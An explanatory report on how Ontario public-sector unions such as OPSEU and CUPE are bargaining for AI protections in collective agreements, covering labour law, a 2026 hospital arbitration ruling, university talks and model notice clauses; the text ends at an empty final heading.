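# AI safeguards in Ontario public-sector contract talks: what OPSEU and CUPE are asking for, and the 2026 hospital arbitration ruling

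## How public-sector contracts are negotiated in Ontario

Two large public-sector unions in Ontario, OPSEU and CUPE, want their contracts to include rules on artificial intelligence (AI). By October 2026, OPSEU was raising the subject at almost every bargaining table, and CUPE had drawn up guidelines for its negotiators. In August 2026, an arbitration board rejected OPSEU's proposal that hospitals notify the union whenever they expected to use AI.

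The contracts in question are collective agreements between a union and an employer. They set pay and working conditions for a group of employees, known as the bargaining unit, and bind everyone in it, including people who never joined the union. Ontario law sets out how the two sides reach an agreement, and the process differs by sector. Hospital technicians, unlike city clerks, cannot strike for a better contract. That difference affects what each union can hope to win on AI.

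### The unions and the employers they face

OPSEU, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union, represents more than 200,000 workers. CUPE, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, has nearly 310,000 members in Ontario. Both figures come from Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), which drew on a Global News story from the day before, *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* (2026).

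OPSEU's members include civil servants in provincial ministries, college staff, and hospital employees such as technologists and therapists. Others work for Crown agencies, which the province owns but does not run day to day. One is the Liquor Control Board of Ontario (LCBO), the provincial liquor retailer, where OPSEU's unit has about 10,229 people, according to a Government of Ontario list of settlements. CUPE is strongest in municipalities, schools, hospitals and long-term care. Its Local 79 (a local is a union branch) bargains with the City of Toronto for about 12,250 full-time and 16,370 part-time employees. Another local represents some 4,400 office staff, tradespeople, technicians and practical nurses at the Ottawa Hospital, and a third has 387 members in Mississauga's public libraries.

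Depending on the contract, OPSEU and CUPE may negotiate with the province, a Crown agency, an association of hospitals, the colleges' bargaining council, school board trustees or a city's labour relations office. An AI clause that one of them accepts does not bind the others.

### A bargaining round, step by step

According to the Ontario government's guide *Collective bargaining*, either side can begin a round by giving notice to bargain in the last 90 days before the agreement expires, or in another period that the agreement specifies. The two sides must then meet within 15 days unless they choose a different timetable. Expiry dates matter for AI because the technology changes every few months. OPSEU's agreement with the LCBO ends on March 31, 2027, so the ordinary notice period starts at the end of December 2026. CUPE Local 79's agreements with Toronto run to December 31, 2028. Unless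 the city agrees to reopen them, the local must rely until then on whatever wording about technology they already contain.

The two sides then exchange proposals. The law requires both to bargain in good faith and make every reasonable effort to reach an agreement, but it does not require either to concede, so an employer may discuss a proposed AI clause and then reject it. If the negotiators reach a deal, the employees normally vote on it by secret ballot. The parties file the agreement with the Ministry of Labour, which publishes it, so other unions can read and copy any AI language it contains.

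When talks stall, either side can ask the Minister of Labour to appoint a conciliation officer, a neutral official who tries to help them reach an agreement. Ontario's main labour relations statute, the *Labour Relations Act, 1995*, gives the officer 14 days to report, though the parties can extend that. If conciliation fails, the minister usually sends what negotiators call a "no-board" notice, a letter stating that the minister will not appoint a conciliation board, which is a rarely used panel that would make a further attempt at settlement. A strike or lockout (the employer withholding work to put pressure on employees) becomes legal on the 17th day after the notice. If the notice is dated August 1, the first legal day is August 18.

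The union also needs a majority in a secret strike vote, held no earlier than 30 days before the agreement expires. Everyone in the bargaining unit may vote, including employees who are not union members. Once in each round of bargaining, an employer can have the ministry put the employer's last offer to a vote of the employees, bypassing the union's negotiators.

After the old agreement expires, neither side may change the terms of employment without the other's consent until 14 days after the no-board notice. This freeze preserves the employer's existing rights as well as the employees', so it does not clearly stop an employer from buying software it was already free to buy.

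CUPE's school workers were partway through this sequence in late 2026. The Ontario School Board Council of Unions (OSBCU), which bargains for them, wrote to the Crown and the employers' side in August asking to begin talks, according to its *2026 Bargaining Updates* (2026). In November 94.2% of those voting backed a strike mandate, and Aguilar (2026), in *CUPE Ontario education workers vote in favour of strike action*, gave November 30 as the first day of talks. Turnout was 77.5%, according to Wickham (2026), in *Ontario School Board Council of Unions votes 94% in favour of strike*. Aguilar puts the size of the group at over 57,000 workers, while Wickham puts it at over 68,000. The OSBCU's statement on the result called for more staff, safer schools, better working conditions, job security and resources for students, but did not mention AI. A strong mandate helps a union with all its demands,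 but negotiators still have to decide which ones to insist on, and an AI clause competes with staffing and pay.

### Who may strike and who may not

Most employees under the Labour Relations Act may strike once they have met these conditions. However, the Act excludes police and college employees, and it applies to teachers and firefighters only as far as their own statutes provide. It also does not bind the Crown directly. Instead, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Bill 7, Labour Relations and Employment Statute Law Amendment Act, 1995*, put the Act's rules into a separate law for the province's own employees and those of certain agencies.

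| Group | May they strike? | Main statute |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal and university staff, in general | Yes | Labour Relations Act, 1995 |
| School board support staff | Yes | Labour Relations Act, 1995, with the School Boards Collective Bargaining Act, 2014 |
| Teachers | Yes | School Boards Collective Bargaining Act, 2014 |
| College staff | Yes | Colleges Collective Bargaining Act, 2008 |
| Ontario Public Service and designated Crown agencies | Yes, with an essential services agreement | Crown Employees Collective Bargaining Act, 1993 |
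| Provincial correctional officers | No | Crown Employees Collective Bargaining Act, 1993 |
| Hospital and nursing-home staff | No | Hospital Labour Disputes Arbitration Act (HLDAA) |
| Ambulance workers | Some, with an essential services agreement | Ambulance Services Collective Bargaining Act, 2001 |
| Professional firefighters | No | Fire Protection and Prevention Act, 1997 |
| Municipal police | No | Community Safety and Policing Act, 2019 |

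Before a strike can begin, the union and employer must sign an essential services agreement listing the work that must continue during it. *Ontario labour relations*, an undated online guide, places LCBO staff under the Crown employees' statute. College bargaining starts much as it does elsewhere in the public sector, since Ontario's *Colleges Collective Bargaining Act, 2008*, also sets a 90-day notice period.

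A single employer can have workers under both systems. The province's settlement list includes an arbitrated agreement between CUPE and the Regional Municipality of Niagara for about 1,400 people in the region's homes for seniors. These employees work for a municipality, but HLDAA treats this kind of home as a hospital.

Where the law bars strikes, it also bars lockouts, and unresolved disputes go to interest arbitration, in which a neutral person or board sets the terms the parties could not settle. A board usually consists of a chair, a union nominee and an employer nominee. The decision is final, and employees do not vote on it. Parties who could legally strike may also choose arbitration. Ontario's roughly 45,000 Catholic teachers, for example, have the right to strike, but the province lists their 2022–2026 agreement as arbitrated.

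At the LCBO, OPSEU could in principle refuse to settle without an AI clause and strike over it. At a hospital it cannot threaten to strike, so if the employer refuses the clause, the union has to persuade an arbitrator to include it.

### Central and local terms

Many Ontario employers bargain together. They settle some terms, called central terms, once for the whole group and leave the rest to local talks at each workplace.

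In 2025, a Board of Arbitration chaired by Sheri Price heard a dispute between the Ontario Nurses' Association (ONA), a union separate from OPSEU and CUPE, and 127 hospitals represented by the Ontario Hospital Association. The central terms in dispute covered about 62,000 nurses and other health professionals. Some of the hospitals employed fewer than 10 nurses and others more than 3,000. ONA gave notice on January 2, and many issues remained unresolved after several days of bargaining and two days of mediation that month. The board held four days of hearings in April and deliberated into June.

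When a union wins an AI clause in central bargaining, the clause applies at every hospital in the central talks, including small ones where the union would have little leverage alone. But the same wording has to suit both a rural hospital with one or two purchased tools and a teaching hospital testing dozens. A refusal also applies at every hospital. Local talks could deal with a specific tool at one site, provided the parties have left that subject to local bargaining.

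School boards also have central talks, in which the Crown takes part, and the parties negotiate even which subjects are central. The secondary teachers' union wants the law behind this arrangement repealed. *‘System itself is the problem’* (Aguilar, 2026) reported in August that the union blamed a "broken system" for stalling negotiations weeks before contracts expired.

### What an employer may decide alone

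Ontario law requires every collective agreement to recognize the union, provide for the collection of dues and the arbitration of grievances, and ban strikes and lockouts while the agreement lasts. These required terms do not cover technology. Most agreements also contain a management rights article, which lets the employer run the workplace except where another article limits it. This ordinarily includes choosing equipment and software. The unions want explicit language on AI because, if the contract contains nothing that bears on it, the starting assumption is that management may introduce it.

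Arbitrators limit this assumption through the KVP test, named after the employer in a 1965 case, which they have long applied to rules that management imposes without the union's consent. Such a rule must be reasonable, clear and consistent with the agreement. *AI in the unionized workplace* (2025), a guide for employers, applies the test to software and warns that a company using AI without express authority in the contract, for example in discipline, may face a claim that it has expanded its own rights. The employer would then have to show that it introduced the tool reasonably and did not undermine the agreement or the union's role.

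Such a challenge usually comes after the employer has made its choice, and employees cannot lawfully walk out over it in the meantime. A joint refusal to use the tool could also be an illegal strike if it was designed to restrict output, because the statutory definition of a strike includes slowdowns and other joint action with that aim. The employees' remaining option is a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the agreement.

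### Two kinds of arbitration

Unsettled grievances go to grievance arbitration, in which an arbitrator decides whether a party has broken an existing collective agreement. The decision is binding, and a party can file it in court to enforce it. In interest arbitration, which often involves the same arbitrators, the arbitrator sets the terms of the agreement itself.

A long dispute over nurses' pay has gone through both. In 1975 a nurse claimed overtime for times she had stayed past the end of her shift to brief the next nurse and count drugs. Her agreement promised overtime for "authorized work" beyond normal daily hours. The grievance board dismissed her claim, holding that the end-of-shift report was a routine part of the job that needed no authorization and belonged to her normal hours. Several later arbitrators have rejected that reasoning.

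In 2025 ONA brought the same unpaid minutes to the interest board under Price. By then the hospital agreement had an article that treated up to 15 minutes of reporting at shift change as part of the normal shift. Its wording had been in force since 1981, when an earlier board awarded it. ONA asked the board to replace the article, pointing to nurses' contracts in other provinces and to other unions' agreements with the same hospitals. It did not need to prove that any hospital had broken the article. Contract language can last for decades, so both sides have reason to be careful about what they sign on AI.

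If a hospital introduced a new transcription tool, a grievance arbitrator could decide whether it had broken the technological change clause in its contract. That clause sets out what an employer must do when new technology affects employees, such as give notice or retrain staff. To add a separate duty to give notice of AI, OPSEU would need the hospitals' agreement or an order from an interest arbitration board.

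### What "AI" means at the bargaining table

The term "AI" covers many kinds of products. A chatbot may answer residents' questions about garbage collection, while transcription software turns a doctor's dictation or a recorded visit into notes. Hospitals buy imaging equipment with built-in software that flags suspicious scans. The term also covers algorithmic management, the use of software to schedule, assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. In its evidence to senators, CUPE described employers using such systems to automate hiring and discipline decisions and to set schedules.

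Nobody has a good count of how much AI the public sector uses. In a brief to the Senate, CUPE (2026) said that Statistics Canada does not collect this data, and cited one report suggesting that 23% of municipalities were using AI and more than half were exploring or planning to. CUPE members reported AI in health care, energy, universities and colleges. According to the Western Standard's report on the same brief, CUPE says AI has already replaced workers in jobs including hospital dispatch and food service in long-term care.

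These tools raise different problems in drafting a contract. A scheduling program affects hours and seniority. A transcription tool may take over someone's job, and a program that scores employees' performance should be covered in the articles on discipline. CUPE's *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age* tells locals that there is no single "AI clause" and that they must go through the whole agreement, which seems right given how little the tools have in common.

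Defining AI is harder still. A clause that names particular products will be out of date before the agreement expires. If the clause instead covers any software that learns from data, it will include spam filters and spell-checkers, and an employer can fairly object that it would be sending notices every week. Timing is also difficult because suppliers often add AI through updates to systems the employer bought years ago, and a duty to give notice before "introducing" AI may not clearly apply to those updates.

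Some employers refuse to negotiate over AI at all, according to Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of a provincial labour federation in British Columbia. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026), she says their reasons are that "no one knows what it is yet" and that the technology is moving too fast. Braunwarth disagrees. She also represents a film and theatre workers' local of about 10,000 people, whose collective agreement already defines AI.

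## What OPSEU and CUPE are doing, and since when

On October 20, 2026, Global News reported that OPSEU was bringing language on current or possible AI use to almost every bargaining table in the province. The union's president, JP Hornick, said OPSEU also had teams writing bargaining guides on AI "in almost every area I can think of". According to Canadian HR Reporter, Hornick worried mainly that members would lose their jobs, that AI would take over parts of their work, and that employers would use it to monitor them. Hornick also wanted workers to have a say before employers introduced AI.

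According to the Global News headline, the unions were pushing "the province" for safeguards, but in many of these talks the employer is a hospital, a university or a city. Global News asked the office of Kinga Surma, the provincial minister responsible for labour relations with civil servants, whether the unions' fears were justified. A spokesperson said the parties should settle such questions in bargaining, according to Torontovka's *Профсоюзы госсектора Онтарио требуют внедрить меры защиты от ИИ на рабочих местах* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the story. The opposition New Democratic Party told Global News that full adoption of AI in the public sector could put more than a million jobs at risk. Torontovka gives no calculation for that figure, which is about twice the combined Ontario membership of OPSEU and CUPE.

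### When the push began

Both unions had started well before October. CUPE's bargaining guide dates from 2025. OPSEU had an AI proposal ready by March 2026, when an arbitration board held hearings on the hospitals' new agreement, which covers 14,000 employees. AI was one of about 20 non-wage issues the union brought to the board, according to Canadian HR Reporter's account of the award. The board met in private between May and July and rejected the proposal on August 17, before Hornick described the campaign to Global News.

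The hospital agreement and OPSEU's agreement with the LCBO both end on March 31, 2027. OPSEU could then try again by proposing similar AI language in both sets of talks, though it has the right to strike only at the LCBO.

CUPE has also lobbied the federal government. In its March 2026 brief to senators, it asked for laws requiring employers to consult and negotiate when they introduce AI. In September, CUPE (2026) argued for transparency, consultation and legal protections at a federal council on labour and AI. New federal laws would have limited effect in Ontario, because provincial law governs most of the contracts discussed here.

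Hornick kept campaigning publicly after the October story. According to a headline listed on November 2 in LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*, a collection of links to union news, Hornick told the CBC that bargaining is key to protecting workers and families from the dangers of AI.

### How CUPE tells its locals to prepare

In its online guide *Artificial intelligence*, CUPE writes that AI under human control could help workers deliver good public services, but that "left unchecked" it could harm the quality of work and workers' rights. The guide sets out three steps for a local's bargaining committee to take with help from a representative of the national union. The committee first asks members whether AI is already in their workplace and works out what risks it poses. It then checks the existing agreement for clauses that relate to technology. Last, it chooses new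 contract language and adapts it to the local's needs.

For the first step, CUPE supplies a "workplace scan" of nine yes-or-no questions. The union asks whether the workplace uses chatbots and whether a computer system, instead of a person, sets the work schedule. It also asks whether anyone has had members proofread several slightly different versions of the same text, which CUPE says could be a sign that they are training an AI system. Other questions cover GPS tracking in work vehicles, personal phones that employees must use for work apps, and programs in which employees log their own performance.

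A "yes" to one of these questions doesn't prove that an employer uses AI. A city can track its snowplows by GPS without it, for example. CUPE says only that AI "may already be" in a workplace where someone answers yes, because AI systems usually depend on data gathered while people do their jobs. The scan is therefore more useful for learning what data an employer collects than what software does with it. It will also miss tools that employees never see, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A committee would still have to question the employer, and CUPE also wants contracts to include a right to the answers.

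The second step covers the whole agreement rather than a single "AI clause", because CUPE expects AI to affect work in several ways. One employer may reorganize work and reclassify employees after software takes over a few tasks, while another may try to eliminate a whole classification. The articles on pay rates and layoffs could then matter more to employees than an article with "AI" in its title. The guide's checklist therefore has 19 topics, including notice of new technology, limits on monitoring, layoffs and minimum staffing. Several items would be useful with or without AI, such as five working days of training a year and a right to disconnect after hours.

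No local is likely to win all of this at once, and CUPE expects its locals to build on what they have in every round of bargaining. Spreading the demands across different articles also helps, because an employer that refuses to discuss AI may still agree to a better retraining article. But it makes the campaign hard for outsiders to follow, since a local that asks for tighter limits on contracting out may be thinking of AI, private contractors or both, and its proposal may not mention AI.

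The published guide is only an outline. Locals that want the detailed version must ask their national representative for it.

### York University and the University of Toronto

Among the Ontario contract talks open in autumn 2026, those at two Toronto universities have the best public documentation on AI. Unlike hospital employees, university staff can generally strike.

CUPE 3903 represents teaching assistants, contract faculty and graduate assistants at York University. It gave York a full package of proposals in July 2026 and added four more in August. Alam (2026) reported in the campus newspaper article *CUPE 3903 advances bargaining stage* that some of the proposals deal with AI tools such as YU Aura. Janelle Hanna, a contract instructor on the union's bargaining team, said these tools give wrong answers and create extra work for teaching staff. That complaint is about workload, which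 was not among Hornick's three worries.

The union applied for conciliation on September 25. In October York University tabled a counterproposal on AI, according to its running record of the talks, *CUPE 3903 Collective Bargaining* (2026), which does not describe the offer. Hanna told Alam that it was a joint committee that could discuss AI policies but not meaningfully enforce anything, and that members needed "real article language" instead. York did not answer the newspaper's questions in time for publication, so the only public description of the offer comes from the union.

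If Hanna's description is right, York has offered something CUPE recommends. The guide's checklist includes a technology committee to monitor new systems and make recommendations, but also firmer duties, such as advance notice and a ban on using AI in discipline. With only a committee in the contract, the union could probably file a grievance if York refused to hold the meetings, but not if York ignored the committee's advice.

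The two sides first met jointly with the conciliation officer on November 13 and bargained again without the officer on November 17. They then agreed to seven more dates, the last on December 17. York University had reported progress on AI in October. In its update after the November 17 meeting, it listed health benefits, health and safety, and long-service teaching appointments among the items moving forward, but did not mention AI. It had not announced an agreement on AI by then.

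Four CUPE locals at the University of Toronto are coordinating their talks. They represent library staff, childcare workers, service workers such as caretakers, and contract academic staff. Three of them held a full-day workshop on AI with a United Steelworkers local on March 4, 2026. By June, their bargaining teams were drafting proposals to protect jobs, workers' data and "educational integrity", according to CUPE's *Coordinated Bargaining Bulletin # 1* (2026). The bulletin criticizes how the university has adopted AI but describes the technology as useful for repetitive tasks and research.

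The postdoctoral researchers' unit was the first of these groups to reach the table, in April. It asked the university for information about its AI plans. According to CUPE 3902's *Unit 5 Bargaining Update #2* (2026), the university answered that there was "no master plan" and that any changes to postdocs' work would come case by case, at the discretion of the researchers who supervise them. The union accused the university of feigning ignorance, given its public announcements about AI. The university's answer may have been accurate, since research labs tend to choose their own tools. If so, a promise of notice from the central administration would not help the union much, because the administration might not know what each lab is using.

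The postdocs also proposed bargaining jointly with the teaching assistants' unit on common subjects, including AI. The university said it had "no interest", according to CUPE 3902. Unless the university changes its position, each unit will have to negotiate its own AI wording, which may differ between groups of employees on the same campus.

By early December, the locals had presented an AI proposal meant to protect members' privacy and job security, and the university had not responded, according to *University of Toronto workers are bargaining together for a better deal* (García Contreras, 2026). Members object to the use of their course notes to train AI systems without their consent, and they fear for their jobs as chatbots are introduced as virtual teaching assistants. The article, published in a socialist magazine, relies on union sources and does not give the text of the proposal.

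### School boards

The largest set of open talks is in the schools, where the unions' published material contains very little on AI. Callan (2026), in *Ontario's teaching unions serve bargaining notice to kick off contract talks*, reported that the province's teaching unions gave notice to bargain at the start of June. By September they were still arguing over which subjects belonged in central talks and which in local ones. The secondary teachers' union, OSSTF (2026), told its members that the two sides had to agree on this split before exchanging proposals, and that the remaining disagreements had gone to the Ontario Labour Relations Board. The elementary teachers' union, ETFO, objected to moving items such as local training funds to the central table. Until the parties or the labour board settle the split, a teachers' union cannot be sure whether it would raise AI in central or local talks.

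OSSTF's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory* (Fenn, 2026) gives members guidance on privacy, accuracy and ethics in their own use of AI, which is different from asking employers for contract language.

CUPE's school workers had set their priorities about a year before their November strike vote. In a flyer of draft priorities, CUPE-OSBCU (2026) listed wages, staffing, benefits, vacation, hours and violence at work, but not AI. The flyer also calls for contract language to protect jobs, "including newly created jobs", which could help if a school board tried to replace staff with software. But the council was probably thinking of budget cuts, since its public case for starting talks early, in CUPE's *Ontario education workers call for early bargaining to resolve underfunding*, was about staff shortages and looming layoffs.

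The final proposals may differ from the draft. CUPE Local 4186's *OSBCU Central Table Bargaining Proposals* (2025) gives highlights on the local's website, and members received the full document by email. The full version could include an AI proposal, but if it does, the council has not made it a prominent part of its campaign.

### The civil service, colleges, cities and Crown agencies

Some of the province's biggest public-sector contract talks had ended by autumn 2026 or had not yet begun. AMAPCEO, a separate union for professional staff in the civil service, voted in August 2025 to accept an agreement that runs to 2028 (AMAPCEO, *OPS members vote to ratify 2025–2028 collective agreement*, 2025). CUPE's agreements with the City of Toronto and OPSEU's with the LCBO were also still in force.

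OPSEU's bargaining survey for the civil service drew 9,402 respondents across the ministries (OPSEU, 2025), so the union was clearly preparing for a round of bargaining. The survey does not establish whether OPSEU then made an AI proposal, or whether those talks were still open a year later.

College support staff went on strike in 2025. During the strike, the College Employer Council said the employers had improved their offer on technological change (*Strike continues after union ultimatum*, 2025).

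### What outsiders can check

Hornick's statement about "almost every" table is a union leader's summary to a reporter. OPSEU has not published a list of the tables or the wording it is using at each. AMAPCEO tells its own members that unions do not typically share specific proposals during negotiations because doing so could weaken their position.

Some of OPSEU's written proposals are public. *Union Non-Economic Proposals to Amend the Collective Agreement* (2024), a 43-page document with new wording in bold, contains its demands to the LCBO. *Full-Time Support Staff Bargaining 2025* (2025) presents its proposals to the colleges in the same format. A similar document from any of the 2026 negotiations would show outsiders whether OPSEU is asking for a binding limit on AI or only a promise to discuss it. At York, any member of CUPE 3903 may sit in on bargaining, but this does not make the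 text public.

Unusually, OPSEU's hospital proposal is public, because the arbitration board described it in its reasons for rejecting it. Successful proposals appear only in the finished agreements, and a search of those for "artificial intelligence" would miss any AI protection written into a general article on layoffs or training.

Nobody has published a count of the Ontario bargaining tables with an AI proposal, or of the employers that have agreed to one. CUPE may not have a full count of its own successes either, since on its website it asks locals that have negotiated AI language to get in touch so that others can build on it.

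## Notice and consultation before AI is introduced

Employers regularly bring in AI systems without informing or consulting workers or their unions, according to CUPE's *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026), its March brief to senators. The clauses in the opening part of CUPE's bargaining guide would therefore require employers to give the union information and a chance to discuss it. An employer that followed all of these clauses could still buy an AI system without the union's consent, but the union would have time to ask for changes and prepare its members.

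### What the employer would disclose

CUPE recommends that employers give the union a yearly list of the digital technology they use and the personal data they collect. Employers would separately have to give advance notice of new technology and new data collection. CUPE also wants employees to be protected from discipline if they raise concerns about the technology or data collection.

Employers may find it hard to list the AI tools they use. In 2025 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organization, negotiated over AI with an alliance of unions representing about 62,000 of its employees. The unions repeatedly asked for an inventory of Kaiser's AI tools, and managers answered each time that compiling one might not be feasible. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) attributes this partly to Kaiser's decentralized structure, in which regions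 and units buy their own systems. Still, employers have their own reasons to make the list, because they will struggle to check their tools for privacy or safety problems if they don't know which ones they have.

Because a notice might contain little more than a product name, CUPE also asks for an impact assessment before the employer uses a new technology and every year afterward. The employer would have to explain the technology's purpose and consider whether it could achieve that purpose another way. It would identify the risks, the measures to reduce them and the person or department responsible. It would also state where the servers are, how long it will keep the data and how it plans to destroy it. The yearly assessment is useful because employers find new uses for old tools. For example, a city could buy a system to route its repair trucks and later use it to compare the drivers.

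CUPE's published outline has no rule for what happens if an assessment finds a serious risk, and it does not expressly require the employer to give the union a copy of the assessment. A local would want to add both provisions. The union goes further on health and safety, proposing that the employer assess the hazards of new technology with the workplace's joint health and safety committee and address them immediately.

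The joint technology committee in CUPE's checklist, which could only make recommendations, would look at workload, the intensity and variety of work, and training.

Finally, CUPE wants the employer's contracts with outside suppliers to conform to the collective agreement. For example, if a hospital had promised staff that it would delete recordings after 30 days, it could not sign with a supplier that kept them for a year.

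### The parts of a technological change clause

Many hospital employees already have some right to notice under an article that covers technology in general. Hawkesbury and District General Hospital's *Collective Agreement* contains the central language that OPSEU and the participating hospitals used from April 2022 to March 2025. CUPE (2015), in a members' guide updated in 2023, describes an article with much the same duties in its own central hospital agreement. In its next round of bargaining with the hospitals, OPSEU asked for a separate duty to give notice of AI, but the arbitration board refused.

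| Part of the clause | OPSEU's hospital agreement, 2022–2025 | What CUPE's bargaining guide would change |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change the hospital "has decided to introduce" that will significantly change employees' status | New or updated equipment, materials or technology, or a "change in deployment", with digital systems expressly included |
| Notice period | In advance, "so far as is practicable" | Longer notice |
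| Contents of the notice | No requirements | More information |
| Consultation | Discuss the effect on employment status and consider ways to reduce harm | Deadlines for meetings and a stronger purpose |
| Retraining | Up to six months, at the hospital's expense | A right to training, or a longer period |
| Pay and jobs | No cut in pay rates during training | No loss of earnings, and continued employment in a job the agreement covers |
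| Arbitration | The general grievance procedure | An express right to refer disputes to arbitration |

The trigger matters most because none of the other duties apply without it. The hospital article does not define "status", and the rest of it deals largely with layoffs and retraining, so a hospital can argue that the article covers only people who lose their jobs or hours, not people whose work changes. The article also excludes casual part-time employees.

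Some clauses require notice in fewer cases. In Alberta, the health care union HSAA has an article that requires notice only if the change "will displace Employees". Law Insider's *Technological or procedural changes*, a page from an online library of contract wording, includes one clause requiring three months' notice of equipment that "will result" in a smaller staff. Another requires six months' notice of equipment that "might result" in displacement, staff cuts or changes to job classifications. "Might" is much more useful for AI, because employers often buy it before they know how it will affect staffing. Under "will", an employer that sincerely expects no job losses doesn't have to give notice, even if it turns out to be wrong.

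The notice period in the hospital article is also weak, since the hospital can claim that earlier notice was not practicable. A nearly identical hospital clause in Law Insider's *Common use of ARTICLE TECHNOLOGICAL CHANGE Clause in Contracts* instead requires notice of "at least thirty (30) days". A fixed period is easier to enforce, though 30 days is short if employees need six months of training.

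OPSEU could file a grievance if a hospital gave no notice or refused to hold the discussion. But an arbitrator who upheld it would have little basis in this article for ordering the hospital to keep more staff, because the hospital promised only to discuss the effects and consider ways to reduce them. Some agreements go much further. Law Insider reproduces a clause under which the two sides must start bargaining within 14 days of the notice over the effects of the change and any amendments to the agreement. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to arbitration. The arbitrator could then write new terms in the middle of a contract, as an interest arbitrator does at the end of one, and employers have good reason to resist that. In its outline, CUPE asks for "referral to arbitration" without specifying which kind of dispute an arbitrator could settle, so each local would have to decide how much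 to ask for.

### A hypothetical example: software that drafts clinical notes

In this invented example, a hospital wants software that records a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. For simplicity, one union represents both the physiotherapists, who would check the drafts, and the hospital's eight medical transcriptionists, who type up notes from dictation. The hospital signs a contract with a supplier on March 15, 2027, and starts a pilot with ten physiotherapists on April 12. It plans to extend the software to every department on October 4 and to begin eliminating five of the eight transcription jobs the same day.

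Under the ordinary hospital clause, the union may hear nothing in the spring, because the hospital can say that a pilot changes nobody's status. The ten physiotherapists spend part of each day correcting drafts, but their jobs, hours and pay stay the same. In late August the hospital decides to go ahead with the full rollout and the job cuts, and it notifies the union on September 7, 27 days before the rollout. The two sides discuss ways to reduce the harm, and the hospital trains employees who need new skills. It must also follow the separate rules on layoff notice, which may delay the departures beyond October.

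The union could argue that the hospital planned the cuts all along and should have given notice in March, but it would need to act quickly. Under CUPE's hospital agreement, for example, the union has 14 days from the events to file a policy grievance (a complaint on behalf of the whole bargaining unit), although an arbitrator may extend that limit. Even if the union won, the ruling would come after the hospital had committed to the supplier.

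CUPE's published outline gives no number of days, so this example assumes the local has won 90 days' notice and a first meeting within 14 days. For a pilot planned for April 12, the hospital must notify the union by January 12 and meet it by January 26. The hospital's impact assessment explains what the software is for, where the recordings go and who is responsible for errors. The physiotherapists ask for time in their schedules to check drafts, and the transcriptionists point out mistakes in sample notes. The hospital can reject these suggestions, but because it has not yet signed anything, it can also use them in its talks with the supplier. The pilot begins as planned.

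The October rollout counts as a "change in deployment", so the hospital must give a second notice by July 6. The transcriptionists find out nine weeks earlier than under the ordinary clause and can begin retraining over the summer. They would also have CUPE's guarantee of earnings and continued employment, which would probably matter more to them than the extra nine weeks.

The same clause can delay the project if the hospital gives notice late. If it notified the union only when it signed the contract on March 15, the 90 days would run until June 13, and the pilot would start nine weeks late.

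In a real Ontario dispute over similar work, the hospital in Perth and Smiths Falls laid off its medical transcriptionists and gave their work to Nuance, whose own transcriptionists used new software. According to CUPE, an arbitrator ruled in 2020 that this was improper contracting out, even if the software was also a technological change. The union won under the article on contracting out, not under its right to notice. If the hospital had run the software itself, without outside transcriptionists, the union might not have had that argument.

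### When AI arrives in an update

Suppose the same imaginary hospital bought an X-ray system in 2023. On October 25, 2027, the supplier announces an update for November 15. Along with security fixes, the update adds an AI feature that checks each image and prompts the technologist to retake any it classifies as unclear.

Under the ordinary clause, the hospital has probably not "decided to introduce" anything, and nobody's status has changed. The technologists discover the feature when they log in. Some may find it helpful, and others may find that it slows them down or casts doubt on their judgment in front of patients, but the union has no right to discuss it in advance.

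CUPE's definition covers updates, so the hospital must give 90 days' notice. It would have had to notify the union by August 17, about ten weeks before it heard of the feature. If the supplier allows the AI feature to be switched off, the hospital can install the security fixes on time and leave the feature off until late January. Otherwise, it must either break the agreement or run its X-ray machines without the fixes. A workable clause would need an exception for urgent updates and would start the notice period when the employer learns of a feature.

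CUPE's wording could also produce too many notices. It applies to "any digital system", and a hospital may install hundreds of updates a year. If it reported every one, the union would have trouble finding the few that mattered. Restricting the duty to AI would shorten the list but start arguments about what AI is. Many German companies have works councils, which are elected bodies that represent employees and have legal rights to take part in some decisions. Of the council members surveyed in 2025, 28% reported disputes with management over the definition of AI, up from 22% a year earlier, according to *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026).

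A better rule could require the employer to give notice whenever an update changes employees' tasks, collects new data about them or gives software a part in decisions about them. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written to advise employers, similarly recommends writing agreements around categories of AI use instead of named systems.

### Suppliers, purchases and advisory committees

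These duties all fall on the employer, which may not know much about the product either. A supplier can describe a new feature as "improved image processing" without mentioning AI. In its brief to senators, CUPE complained that developers and employers provide so little information that bias in a system can be difficult to detect. The collective agreement does not bind the supplier, so the employer has to put a duty to disclose new AI features into the purchase contract, and it has the most leverage before it signs. Even then, a large software company may refuse to change its standard terms for a small hospital.

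Notice can also come too late to influence the purchase. The 90 days in the example are counted back from the day the hospital starts using the software, so a hospital could sign a contract a year before that day, tell the union only after signing, and still comply. Union members at Kaiser described managers buying tools before asking for workers' views. In other cases, managers asked for input and then did not use it.

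The Kaiser unions wanted to take part from a project's "inception", meaning when managers first define the problem they want to solve. Managers doubted that this was practical, and some considered the start of implementation planning the earliest realistic stage. One warned that a contractual promise of involvement "at inception" would cause grievances, because ideas and pilots start in many places and nobody could say when a project had begun. The objection is fair, but a contract can tie notice to an event that leaves a record, such as a call for bids.

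CUPE's hospital agreement already gives locals one way to get information earlier. The hospital must involve the union from the start of its budget process, to the extent that the budget affects staffing, and must share the relevant financial and staffing information. A local that asks about software at this stage may learn of planned cuts before the hospital has "decided to introduce" anything.

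A technology committee would give the union a regular place to raise such questions. OPSEU's hospital agreement already provides for a labour-management committee that meets every two months, and either side can request a meeting with 14 days' written notice and an agenda. A new committee with the same advisory role would add expertise and time but little power, which is also the union's complaint about York University's reported offer.

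Who sits on a committee can make a difference. Kaiser and its unions agreed to a national task force of five union and five management members. It also makes recommendations, but its management members are to include senior leaders with authority over technology spending, so the unions can put their case directly to the people who approve purchases. An Ontario local could ask for the same, and for written reasons whenever the employer rejects a recommendation.

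### The case for early notice, and its cost

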